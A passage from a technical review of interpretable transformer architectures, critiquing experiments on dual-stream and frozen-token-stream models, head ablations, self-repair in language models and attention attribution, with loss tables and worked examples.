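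$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_k O_{mk}\, \alpha^{(k)}_{ij}\, V_{kh}\Big)\, e_{j,h}$$

in the frozen mode. A reader can print both tables and do the multiplication. The numbers are far from equal. In one trained model, Kerce and Fox found that the largest rose from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 3.5 in the last, and some were negative. The raw attention map can therefore still mislead.

They describe the four options as a hierarchy in which each can approximate anything that those before it can do:

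$$\text{Identity} \subset \text{Independent} \subset \text{Kronecker} \subset \text{Dense}.$$

The middle step is wrong, as two heads with two numbers each are enough to show. The matrices have the forms

$$\text{independent: } \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Kronecker: } \begin{pmatrix} aI & bI \\ cI & dI \end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are any two-by-two matrices, $I$ is the identity and $a$ to $d$ are single numbers. Suppose we want to swap the two numbers inside head 1 and leave head 2 alone. Independent mixing can do this with the right $A$. Kronecker mixing would need $aI$ to perform the swap, but $aI$ can only make both numbers larger or smaller. The closest it can get, measured entry by entry, is $a = 0$, which erases the slice.

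Kronecker mixing can exchange the slices of head 1 and head 2, which independent mixing cannot. But its 64 parameters can't reproduce every setting of independent mixing's 32,768, so neither contains the other unless each head has only one number. The options therefore can't all be ranked from most to least restricted, and only experiments can show which perform better.

### The cost in prediction

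Kerce and Fox trained small six-layer models on school material about mathematics, science and reading. To compare mixing options, they used a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens and three passes through the training data. The perplexities in the table follow from the losses.

| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Validation loss | Increase in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – | 11.2 |
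| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% | 11.9 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% | 12.2 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% | 13.7 |

Kronecker mixing did slightly better than independent mixing and used a tiny fraction of its parameters, but the 0.02 gap could be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs. Expressing the drop in performance as a percentage of loss makes it look small. The fully independent model's loss is about 8% higher, but its perplexity is about 22% higher.

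Another experiment compared the stream modes, using Kronecker mixing for attention, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and a single pass through the data. The loss was 2.58 for a model with one ordinary stream, 2.67 for the default mode and 2.66 for the frozen mode.

The paper's most useful result for readable weights is that the two dual-stream modes performed almost equally well. The default mode stops values from carrying feed-forward results, and the frozen mode also stops them from carrying what earlier attention layers moved. The extra restriction did not hurt performance in this test, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that chains of heads passing content to one another contributed little in a two-layer model. However, the test used only one run per mode, with a small model trained for one pass over its data.

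Kerce and Fox's headline figure of a 2.5% performance penalty for Kronecker mixing excludes the penalty for having two streams. The dense model they describe as a standard transformer also has separate streams, and their single-stream model has Kronecker mixing, so neither table includes an ordinary transformer. If the two penalties add, including the roughly 3% from the stream comparison would bring the total for the recommended design closer to 6%.

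The companion paper does include an ordinary transformer, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. There Kerce and Fox report these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Increase over standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2M | 1.811 | – |
| Frozen stream, dense mixing | 21.2M | 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Frozen stream, independent attention | 18.5M | 1.906 | 5.2% |
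| Frozen stream, all mixing independent | 13.4M | 2.102 | 16.0% |

Freezing the stream raised the loss only slightly here too, but going from dense to fully independent mixing raised it by 14%, compared with 8% on the school material. Kerce and Fox call the increase in loss from interpretability "bounded and predictable", which is hard to reconcile with that difference.

Some of the drop in performance comes from the models being smaller, not only from the barriers between heads. The difference in size also affects the paper's conclusion that mixing matters more in feed-forward networks than in attention. In a layer of width 512 with eight heads and a hidden width of 2,048, independent mixing removes about 1.8 million feed-forward parameters but only 0.46 million from the value and output steps. A fair comparison would keep the number of parameters equal.

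They also divided a width of 512 among different numbers of heads. Going from 4 heads to 16 lowered the loss from 2.86 to 2.80 and raised the distinctness of the heads' average attention patterns from 0.42 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The attention also became more concentrated. Concentrated patterns overlap less by chance, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the heads perform different functions.

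The paper contains several inconsistencies that limit how much weight its numbers can bear:

- The experimental section describes models with 6 heads, a width of 516 and about 23 million parameters, while the appendix gives 8 heads, a width of 512 and about 29 million.
- The four losses for the mixing options appear twice, once as results for the default mode and once for the frozen mode.
- The frozen mode with Kronecker mixing and a vocabulary of 8,000 has a loss of 2.66 in the comparison of modes but 1.84 in a later test. The lower figure is close to the losses on TinyStories, so the later test may have used other data.

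Comparing losses only within the same table is safest. The code might answer these questions, but the paper has a placeholder instead of a link to it. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their tidy school texts probably make interpretable structure easier to learn than ordinary web text would, and that the performance penalties may grow in larger models.

### Removing one stream

To check that the streams serve different functions, Kerce and Fox removed or replaced one stream at a time in a trained model in the default mode, which uses Kronecker mixing for attention.

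| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Set the context stream to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |
| Replace the token stream with random tokens' embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Set the token stream to zero | 3.89 | 36% |

They conclude that the token stream carries the essential information and the context stream refines it. How well the results support this depends on the point at which they removed the streams, which they don't specify. Zeroing the token stream at the input would leave both streams empty, so the model would have no information about the text. A loss of 3.89, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 49 tokens, seems too low for that. They probably removed the streams near the output, after the layers had used them.

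On that interpretation, the small effect of removing the context stream is encouraging for attribution, because it suggests that most of the direct input to the prediction comes from the part that a reader can trace back to embeddings. Removing the stream would not measure how much it had already contributed by setting attention weights.

The result doesn't carry over to the frozen mode, which Kerce and Fox recommend for transparency. In this mode, everything that attention fetches goes to the context stream. Without that stream, the model would have only the current token and could at best guess which token usually follows it. The context stream would then be the essential one, because it holds different information in this mode.

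Their discussion of the random embeddings also misreads the table. They write that random embeddings did more damage than zeros, citing "28% versus 36%", and infer that the model depends on the specific structure of the token stream. But the figures show that random embeddings did less damage. Since random embeddings contain no more information about the text than zeros do, nearly a quarter of the damage from zeroing must have come from something else, perhaps giving the model a vector of an unfamiliar size. The remaining damage does support the modest claim that it matters which tokens are in the stream.

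### Sharpening the attention

In their last test, Kerce and Fox made trained models attend more sharply, without retraining them. They multiplied every score by a factor $s$ just before the softmax, which turns the weights into

$$\alpha_{ij}(s) = \frac{\alpha_{ij}^{\,s}}{\sum_n \alpha_{in}^{\,s}}.$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a factor of 16 changes them to 0.998 and 0.002. Only near ties remain split between tokens, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 become about 0.65 and 0.35. At that setting, most heads put nearly all their weight on one token, much like the heads of a Transformer Program. Kerce and Fox argue that a model that depends on blending several tokens in the right proportions should break down, whereas one that has learned to select individual tokens should keep working.

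| Mixing for attention | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=4$ | $s=8$ | $s=16$ | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 27% |
| Dense, with gates | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.39 | 27% |

The gates, which can switch off a head, come from Qiu and colleagues. No model collapsed, and Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that the architectures learn discrete algorithms.

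The experiment can't show whether the architecture helped, because every model in it had a frozen token stream and an ordinary transformer might have done just as well. Stricter separation between heads did not help, since the model with dense mixing degraded less than the one with independent mixing.

Kronecker mixing has the smallest increase partly because it starts from a higher loss. Its loss matches that of dense mixing at a factor of 8 and is 0.02 lower at 16. Kerce and Fox report that the area under its loss curve is 2.6% smaller than for dense mixing. Joining the five points in the table with straight lines gives areas of 30.9 for Kronecker and 30.8 for dense, so the printed losses do not show this advantage.

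It is also unclear whether a 16% to 27% increase in loss is small, since it corresponds to a 35% to 67% increase in perplexity. The natural comparison would be the loss with equal attention weights, a check that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran on recurrent networks in 2019. Sharpening would have removed much of what attention contributes if equal weights raised the loss to 2.5, but very little if they raised it to 5. Kerce and Fox attribute the higher loss to overconfidence rather than wrong choices of token, but they report no calibration measure that would distinguish the two.

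Their description of normal attention is also doubtful. They say that it typically spreads over two or three tokens, which would make selection a small change. But in the experiment on the number of heads, the average entropy with six heads was 2.9, which is as spread out as equal attention to about 18 tokens, or 7 if they measured entropy in bits. A few very diffuse heads could have raised the average, so the other heads may still spread their attention over only two or three tokens.

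A sharpened attention map is easier to read because nearly all the weight is on one token. But it describes the sharpened model, which predicts less well and may select different tokens than the original model does.

Kerce and Fox suggest that Kronecker mixing held up better than independent mixing because heads can compensate for one another's errors, as when head 3 selects a poor token and heads 0 and 4 make up for it. They don't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with one of their reasons for building the architecture, which was that ordinary transformers compensate for a damaged component and so make it hard to see what that component did. Kerce later found that models with a frozen stream still compensate for such damage unless their training is also changed.

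## Intervention tests on models with a frozen token stream

With a frozen token stream, the vector behind each attention weight comes from a single token at every layer. This follows from the equations, but whether it also makes a model easier to decompose is an empirical question. A head could still do several jobs at once, and switching it off might then reveal little about any of them. Two papers from March 2026, one by Kerce and Fox and the other by Kerce, tested this on small models by suppressing selected heads.

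### The Late Fusion Architecture

Kerce and Fox call their main design the Late Fusion Architecture (LFA) because it keeps the token and context streams apart until the output layer adds them. The token stream does stay separate until then, but the context stream mixes token and context information from the first layer on.

LFA and its three comparison models are the TinyStories models from the previous section. Each has six layers, six heads per layer and a width of 384. The table lists their sizes and losses, along with the main results of the tests described below.

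| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Best head on pronouns | Stability | Effect of suppressing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2M | 1.81 | 46.9% | 19% | −0.298 |
| Frozen stream, dense mixing | 21.2M | 1.84 | – | – | – |
| LFA: frozen stream, independent attention | 18.5M | 1.91 | 48.3% | 42% | −0.158 |
| Frozen stream, all mixing independent | 13.4M | 2.10 | – | 11% | −0.672 |

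The frozen-stream model with dense mixing would be the most useful comparison, because it comes closest to changing only the stream. Kerce and Fox write that freezing alone produced no specialised heads, but they give no test results for this model. Any advantage of LFA over the standard transformer could therefore come from the frozen stream, from the barriers between heads, or from both.

### Pronouns and swapped nouns

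The first test measures where a head attends when the model reads a pronoun. One prompt is "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", and a second version swaps the two nouns. In both, "it" should refer to the key, since a key is a tool and a box is a container. Other prompts depend on gender ("Sarah and Tom went to the park. She played") or number ("The dogs and the cat ran. They stopped"). Kerce and Fox marked the correct noun for each of the 29 pronouns in the 13 prompts. A head succeeds on a pronoun when it gives that noun its largest weight.

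The best LFA head succeeded 48.3% of the time and the best standard head 46.9%. The gap is less than half of one case in 29. (Oddly, 46.9% isn't a whole number of cases out of 29, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

Kerce and Fox put more emphasis on where the good heads are. With layers numbered from 0 to 5, LFA's five strongest pronoun heads are all in layers 3 and 4, while the standard model's best two are in layers 1 and 3. They also compare LFA's five heads, which succeeded 37% to 48% of the time, with the heads at the same positions in the standard model, which succeeded 5% to 13% of the time. This comparison means very little because heads get their roles during training, so there is no reason to expect heads at the same position in two models to do the same thing. Almost any model would look specialised if its best heads were compared with arbitrary heads in another model. It is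 fairer to count all heads with a success rate above 30%, of which LFA has 12 and the standard model has 7.

*Stability* is the share of heads that keep the same target when the nouns swap places. It averaged 42% in LFA and 19% in the standard model, but the denominator is unclear. The definition divides by all the heads, yet six stable heads count as 50% in LFA, and one stable head counts as 12.5%, 20% or 25% in the standard model. In raw counts, which are easier to interpret, LFA had three to six stable heads per pair of prompts and the standard model had one. This is the clearest result in LFA's favour, though it comes from only three pairs and the paper mentions no repeated training runs.

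A stable head can still respond to word order. In one example with the key and the box, LFA's best head gave "key" a weight of 0.303 in one order and 0.409 in the other. A standard head gave it 0.226 and 0.324. Each head's weight changed by about 0.10, although Kerce and Fox present the LFA head as tracking meaning regardless of position.

### Measuring dependence on position

To find heads that follow word order, Kerce and Fox define a position-dependence score. Let $\alpha_{\text{last}}$ be the weight from the pronoun to the correct noun when that noun comes second, and $\alpha_{\text{first}}$ the weight when it comes first. Over $K$ pairs of prompts, a head's score is

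$$\mathrm{PDS} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^{(k)}_{\text{last}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^{(k)}_{\text{first}}\right|.$$

They call a head with a score above 0.075 a recency head, meaning it favours the more recent noun. Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that consistently favours the earlier noun would also qualify.

The paper's main comparison is between a maximum score of 0.276 for LFA and 0.058 for the standard transformer, but the second figure covers only the last layer. Over all layers, the standard transformer's maximum is 0.19, from a head in layer 1. Kerce and Fox take their comparison as evidence that position remains a separate, observable signal in LFA but dissolves by the third layer of an ordinary transformer. However, a head in layer 4 of the standard model still scores 0.12.

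It is also unclear which scores count as good. A head that finds the key with the same weight in either order scores zero. That counts as a success in the stability test, but in the argument about dissolving, a low score is taken as a sign that the model has lost track of position. Neither reading follows from the score alone, because a model can store positions in its vectors without using them to choose between two nouns.

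The scores show an overlap that weakens the case for separate mechanisms. LFA's best pronoun head scores 0.23, three times the cut-off, so it is a recency head by the paper's definition. Two more of the six heads the paper lists as stable pass the cut-off. In the standard model, the best pronoun head is the one that scores 0.19. So in both models, the head most useful for finding the right noun is also strongly sensitive to word order.

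### Suppressing the recency heads

The main experiment sets the outputs of the recency heads to zero. If separate heads handle position and meaning, this should leave the preference for the meaningful noun intact. Kerce and Fox measured that preference on 58 prompts as the average weight from the pronoun to the tool, minus the average weight to the container. They report each change as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. Researchers often call a $d$ of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

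Suppression gave a $d$ of −0.158 in LFA, −0.298 in the standard transformer and −0.672 in the fully independent model. The abstract contrasts LFA's result with "catastrophic entanglement in baselines", using the figure from the fully independent model. Both models have a frozen token stream, so the fourfold difference between them suggests that freezing alone gives no protection. The standard transformer's effect was about 1.9 times as large as LFA's.

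Even LFA's small effect looks different in the original units:

| Model | Heads suppressed | Preference before | Preference after | Share lost | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFA | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| All mixing independent | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

LFA lost most of its very small preference, while the fully independent model lost a smaller share of a larger preference and still ended with more than LFA had at the start. LFA's $d$ is closer to zero because its absolute drop was smaller and its scores varied more between prompts (the figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.032 for LFA and 0.020 for the other model). Kerce and Fox write that LFA's semantic processing remained intact, which is hard to reconcile with an 86% loss of the only semantic preference they measured.

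LFA might also show less damage simply because its recency heads come later. Zeroing a head's output can change attention weights only in later layers. Five of LFA's seven recency heads are in the last two layers, so zeroing them can change few of the weights. Two of the standard model's three are in the first two layers, so zeroing them can affect almost all later attention.

When Kerce and Fox suppressed only LFA's highest-scoring head, the preference rose by about 0.002. That head is in the last layer, so suppressing it could not have changed any attention weights. Perhaps the measure counts a suppressed head's own weights as zero. If so, part of every reported effect comes only from that head's absence from the average.

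The larger limitation is that the experiment measures its outcome in attention weights. It shows how some weights respond to suppressing other heads, but not whether the model's predictions change. A more direct test would suppress those heads, give the model "He used it to", and check whether it still favoured "open", which suits a key. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their models are about a hundred times too small to support claims about practical systems, and that they tested only pronouns and word order.

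### Self-repair

Suppression experiments have a more general weakness, which the second of the two papers tries to remove. Ablating a component means deleting its output or replacing it with something uninformative. A small effect suggests that the component did little, but it could also mean that later components made up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

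In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's top answer.

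Compensation took two forms. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the contribution of attention layer 20, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

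Researchers had earlier suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that training might occasionally break components even without dropout, which would also favor backups, but they call this conjecture.

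Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They separate a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, from the change in that score after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

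In every model family tested, later heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. The repair was usually incomplete, but occasionally it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so the model did better without that head.

Some of this repair needs no backup component at all. The last normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size $S$. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

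$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, if the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has repaired 0.19 of the 0.5 that the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also warn that setting a head's output to zero can change the scale so much that the correct token's score rises, even though the head had been raising it.

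### Backup or ordinary opposition

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the network reacts to damage at all. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other during normal operation. The vectors that consecutive layers add to the residual stream had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, with values reaching −0.4 in places. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, which has published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

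Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up and down. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer added a vector in the direction of the missing one, especially early in the network. They caution that such a drastic change puts the model in an unusual state, and that this compensation could be a separate mechanism from the cancelling that normally occurs.

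They propose that one layer writes features for several possible readings of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this. If something similar happens in a frozen-stream model, a feed-forward network could cancel much of what a head has just added, and the head's weights would not show it.

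Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied those neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict followed roughly a straight line between −1 and 1:

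$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal in the intact model and stops when the signal disappears. This would count as compensation in an ablation study, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers chose components connected to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

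Their framework also shows that zeroing an activation can overshoot. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 would remove the distinction. Setting it to 0 for the true statement goes past the false value and gives a dose of −2, so the ablation injects a strong signal for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true".

Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question at one position in the text, plus a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Released opposition may not fully explain the results. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Heads that had suppressed the copied token almost stopped doing so, as the theory predicts, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the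 direct path from the removed heads to these backups did not reproduce the increase, so at least part of the signal must reach them indirectly.

Under either account, ablation results are hard to interpret because the change in the output combines the component's own contribution with how later components respond to the ablation.

### Adding a loss at every layer

Kerce tries to reduce compensation by changing how the model trains. A standard language model learns only from the error of its final prediction, so early layers can leave work to later ones, and several layers may end up doing similar things. With *per-layer supervision*, every layer has to predict the next token itself. The model passes each layer's vector through the same output matrix that it uses at the end, and training adds the resulting losses:

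$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_5 + 0.1 \sum_{l=0}^{4} \frac{l+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_l.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_5$ is the ordinary loss after the last of six layers. The five extra losses have a combined weight of 0.25, with larger weights for later layers.

The control is a model of the same design, trained on the same school texts without the extra losses. Both models have a frozen token stream, six layers with six heads each, and a width of 384. Both also have gated attention, which Kerce hoped would encourage heads to specialise. For analysis, he multiplies each attention weight by the head's average gate value.

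With the extra losses, 26% of 10,000 predictions reached their final answer by the second layer and kept it, compared with 5% in the control. This is partly because the training directly rewards early answers. The comparison may also overstate the difference, since the control was never trained to make its early layers readable through the output matrix, and those layers could hold useful information in another form.

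### Ablations on three tasks

To test for compensation, Kerce zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. He had grouped the heads by their attention patterns. "Entity" heads attend to mentions of people and things, and "anchor" heads to words that mark grammatical structure. The tasks were keeping a word's capitalisation, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and Winograd problems, which require general knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, "it" must be the trophy.)

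| Task | Test cases | Heads zeroed | With extra losses | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Scaling the entity heads from zero to 1.5 times their normal strength also changed the capitalisation result smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. Kerce concludes that ablation effects were 5 to 23 times larger with per-layer supervision, and that the extra losses exposed separate mechanisms that compensation normally hides.

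The ratio of 23 is not meaningful because it divides one average that may be zero by another. The 95% interval for the Winograd effect runs from −0.38% to 3.12% with the extra losses and from −0.12% to 0.23% without them. Because both intervals include zero, they also give little support to Kerce's suggestion that entity heads interfere with Winograd problems.

The capitalisation result is the largest, but it comes from only eight cases, and the paper reports it with two different sets of figures. A heatmap of the ablation effects shows −2.7% with the extra losses and −0.7% for the control, while the table shows −11.4% and −2.1%. One set may be relative changes and the other percentage points, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The heatmap figures give a ratio of about 4.

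The same heatmap shows that zeroing the control's entity heads lowered its performance on gender by 3.3%, more than any effect shown for the model with extra losses. The control therefore did have last-layer heads that mattered for gender. The table leaves them out because it compares the anchor heads in both models, and those were the important pair only in the model with extra losses.

The comparison may be flawed because the experiment zeroed heads with the same numbers in both models (4 and 5 for entities, 2 and 3 for anchors). As with the pronoun heads in LFA, heads with the same number need not have the same role in separately trained networks. Kerce interprets the control's pattern as tangled processing, but different heads may perform these functions there. Choosing the most important pair separately in each model would be a fairer test.

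The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. Across the 50 cases, the effect had a standard deviation of 6.32% with the extra losses and 0.63% without them. Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the ablated heads influenced many individual answers more strongly, some for better and some for worse. But the paper doesn't report the original probabilities. Halving a probability of 20% changes it by 10 points, while halving 2% changes it by only 1, so a control that gave the correct answers low probabilities would show a narrow spread even if it did not compensate.

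The study also does not measure compensation itself. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect and the change in the output. Without the direct effects, a small result in the control could mean that something repaired the damage or that the two heads contributed little. The second explanation is especially plausible here because the heads are in the last layer, so only one feed-forward network and the final normalisation can compensate.

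A further control would replace the heads' outputs with random vectors of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this for a vision model and found that compensation depended on what the removed part had computed, rather than on the size of the disturbance. Kerce's experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also zeroes last-layer heads, which can raise a correct answer's score by changing the normalisation.

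Even on Kerce's own interpretation, the result is evidence that freezing the token stream doesn't eliminate self-repair. He argues that a frozen stream removes the main channel through which a network can hide redundant computation, but his example of a network that compensates is the control, which also has a frozen stream. The study includes no ordinary transformer, so whether freezing reduces compensation at all remains unknown. It also doesn't test the extra training losses in a model without a frozen stream, and it reports no validation losses, so their effect on prediction quality is unknown.

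Kerce acknowledges that the models are small and that removing redundancy may make a network less robust. No outside group appears to have replicated either study. Research on self-repair in larger models has mostly used ordinary transformers, and Patrawala and colleagues say they do not know whether the cancelling between neighbouring layers develops in models with gated attention.

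## What the designs let a reader infer, and where influence escapes the weights

It is unclear from the ablation experiments whether a frozen token stream makes a model's heads easier to tell apart. Either way, the equations guarantee that each attention weight in every layer multiplies a vector that comes from one token. Backpacks, HiT and Transformer Programs have comparable guarantees, but differ in what sets the weights and what happens to the weighted sum afterwards.

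| Design | What the values contain | What sets the weights | What follows the sum | What a reader can calculate exactly | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Fixed sense vectors of one word | A full transformer that reads the whole text so far | A linear map to the scores | What each word adds to each score | 170M for Hewitt and colleagues; later, a 762M transformer plus sense vectors for Cruz and colleagues |
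| HiT | One patch, or one block after pooling | A query that reflects many patches, and keys from single patches | Normalisation and a linear classifier | Each patch's or block's share of a class score, for a fixed normalisation factor | 82M |
| Transformer Program | One named variable | A rule that matches two named variables | Lookup tables and a linear classifier | Every step, as code | 4 layers of 16 heads, or 6 layers |
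| Dual-Stream, default mode | A mixture of embeddings | Both streams | Feed-forward networks | How much of each embedding the token stream holds, for fixed weights and normalisation | 29M |
| Dual-Stream, frozen mode | One token's embedding | Both streams | Feed-forward networks | What attention adds from each token | 29M |

Only in Transformer Programs can a reader explain the attention weights as well as use them, because the matching rules are part of the code. In the other designs, the exact account of influence starts from the weights and does not explain them. Transformer Programs are also the smallest models here, and extra depth has not helped them much. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of layers to six, the share of answers that were entirely correct rose from 95.75% to 96.50% on nesting with two bracket types and did not improve with one type.

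Unlike the other softmax designs, HiT computes each key from a single patch, so a patch's surroundings can affect its weight only through the query or through competition in the softmax. In Backpacks and Dual-Stream models, the keys contain context, so a token can have a large influence by changing other tokens' keys, even when its own weight is almost zero.

### "Tim saw Sam. Tim"

Suppose a model with a frozen token stream and two layers reads "Tim saw Sam. Tim" and predicts "saw", repeating the earlier pattern. It could do so in four steps:

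1. In layer 1, a head at "saw" attends to the previous token and adds the vector of the first "Tim" to the context stream.
2. The feed-forward network at "saw" turns this into a mark meaning "the previous word is Tim".
3. In layer 2, a head at the last "Tim" has a query that matches keys with this mark. Only the key at "saw" has it.
4. The head copies the embedding of "saw" to the last position, which raises the logit of "saw".

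The mark in step 2 is an assumption, but the model needs some way to tell a copied "Tim" from a "Tim" that belongs at that position. In the version of the frozen stream that Kerce and Fox describe in an appendix, the value and output steps leave embeddings unchanged, so the two would look the same in a key. The query would then match both the first "Tim" and "saw".

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose the layer-2 attention score is 4 for "saw" and 0 for every other position. Suppose also that a weight of 1 on "saw" adds 5 to the logit of "saw", and that the other words' vectors add nothing to it. If we replace the first "Tim" with "Ann", the mark no longer matches the query, and all five scores are 0.

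| | First word | saw | Sam | . | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in "Tim saw Sam. Tim" | 0.017 | 0.932 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Added to the logit of "saw" | 0 | 4.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in "Ann saw Sam. Tim" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Added to the logit of "saw" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replacement lowers the logit by 3.66, so "saw" becomes about 39 times less likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same. Yet the first "Tim" had a weight of 0.017, and its vector added nothing. The weights correctly show that the content came from "saw", but the first "Tim" affected the result only through weight-setting influence.

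The last "Tim" also affects the prediction, because it supplies the query. If it were "Sam", as in "Tim saw Sam. Sam", the query would match the full stop after the earlier "Sam", and the model would predict a full stop. So the prediction depends on both occurrences of "Tim", although neither gets a noticeable weight.

A reader could look for the missing influence in the layer-1 map, where "saw" gives the first "Tim" a large weight. But the maps for both layers would look the same if the layer-2 head had attended to "saw" simply because it is a verb, in which case the first "Tim" would not have mattered. Attention rollout can't distinguish these cases either. If the layer-1 head always attends to the previous token, rollout gives the first "Tim" and "saw" 0.24 each in both cases. Rollout credits "Tim" because it assumes that content moved from "Tim" through "saw", which is impossible with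 a frozen stream.

Taking the key apart gets further. If we leave out constants and hold the normalisation factor fixed, the attention score is proportional to

$$q_i \cdot e_j W_K \;+\; \sum_l q_i \cdot a_j^{(l)} W_K \;+\; \sum_l q_i \cdot f_j^{(l)} W_K,$$

where the sums run over the earlier attention outputs $a_j^{(l)}$ and feed-forward outputs $f_j^{(l)}$ at the source. The left-hand term comes from the source's own word. The middle sum comes from words that attention copied there, and a reader can divide it among those words exactly. In the example, though, the match is in the right-hand sum, where the trail ends at a feed-forward network. If the layer-1 head wrote "Tim" in a distinctive form itself, which dense mixing would allow, the middle sum would reveal it. In the equivalent program of Friedman and colleagues, the code states that the key is the earlier head's output.

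### What the size of a weight can convey

A frozen stream stops attention from moving the contents of the context stream, but a source token's context stream still affects how much weight that token gets. The size of the weight can therefore carry information about the source token's context.

Take a head that attends to two sources, A and B, with attention scores $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$o = \alpha\, u_A + (1-\alpha)\, u_B, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

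The vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$ are fixed, but $s_A$ depends on the context stream at A. If a change in that context changes the weight on A by $\Delta\alpha$, the output changes by $\Delta\alpha\,(u_A - u_B)$. The output of a feed-forward network at the receiving position can then depend on this change.

Suppose a model judges whether a film review is positive, and the context stream at "good" contains a mark if "not" comes before it. Two heads at the end of the review attend to "good". The mark doesn't affect the weight the first head gives "good", but it greatly reduces the weight the second gives it. A feed-forward unit then computes $\max(0,\, a_1 - a_2 - 0.1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts of "good" that the first and second heads deliver.

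| Review | Weight on "good", head 1 | Weight on "good", head 2 | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was good" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
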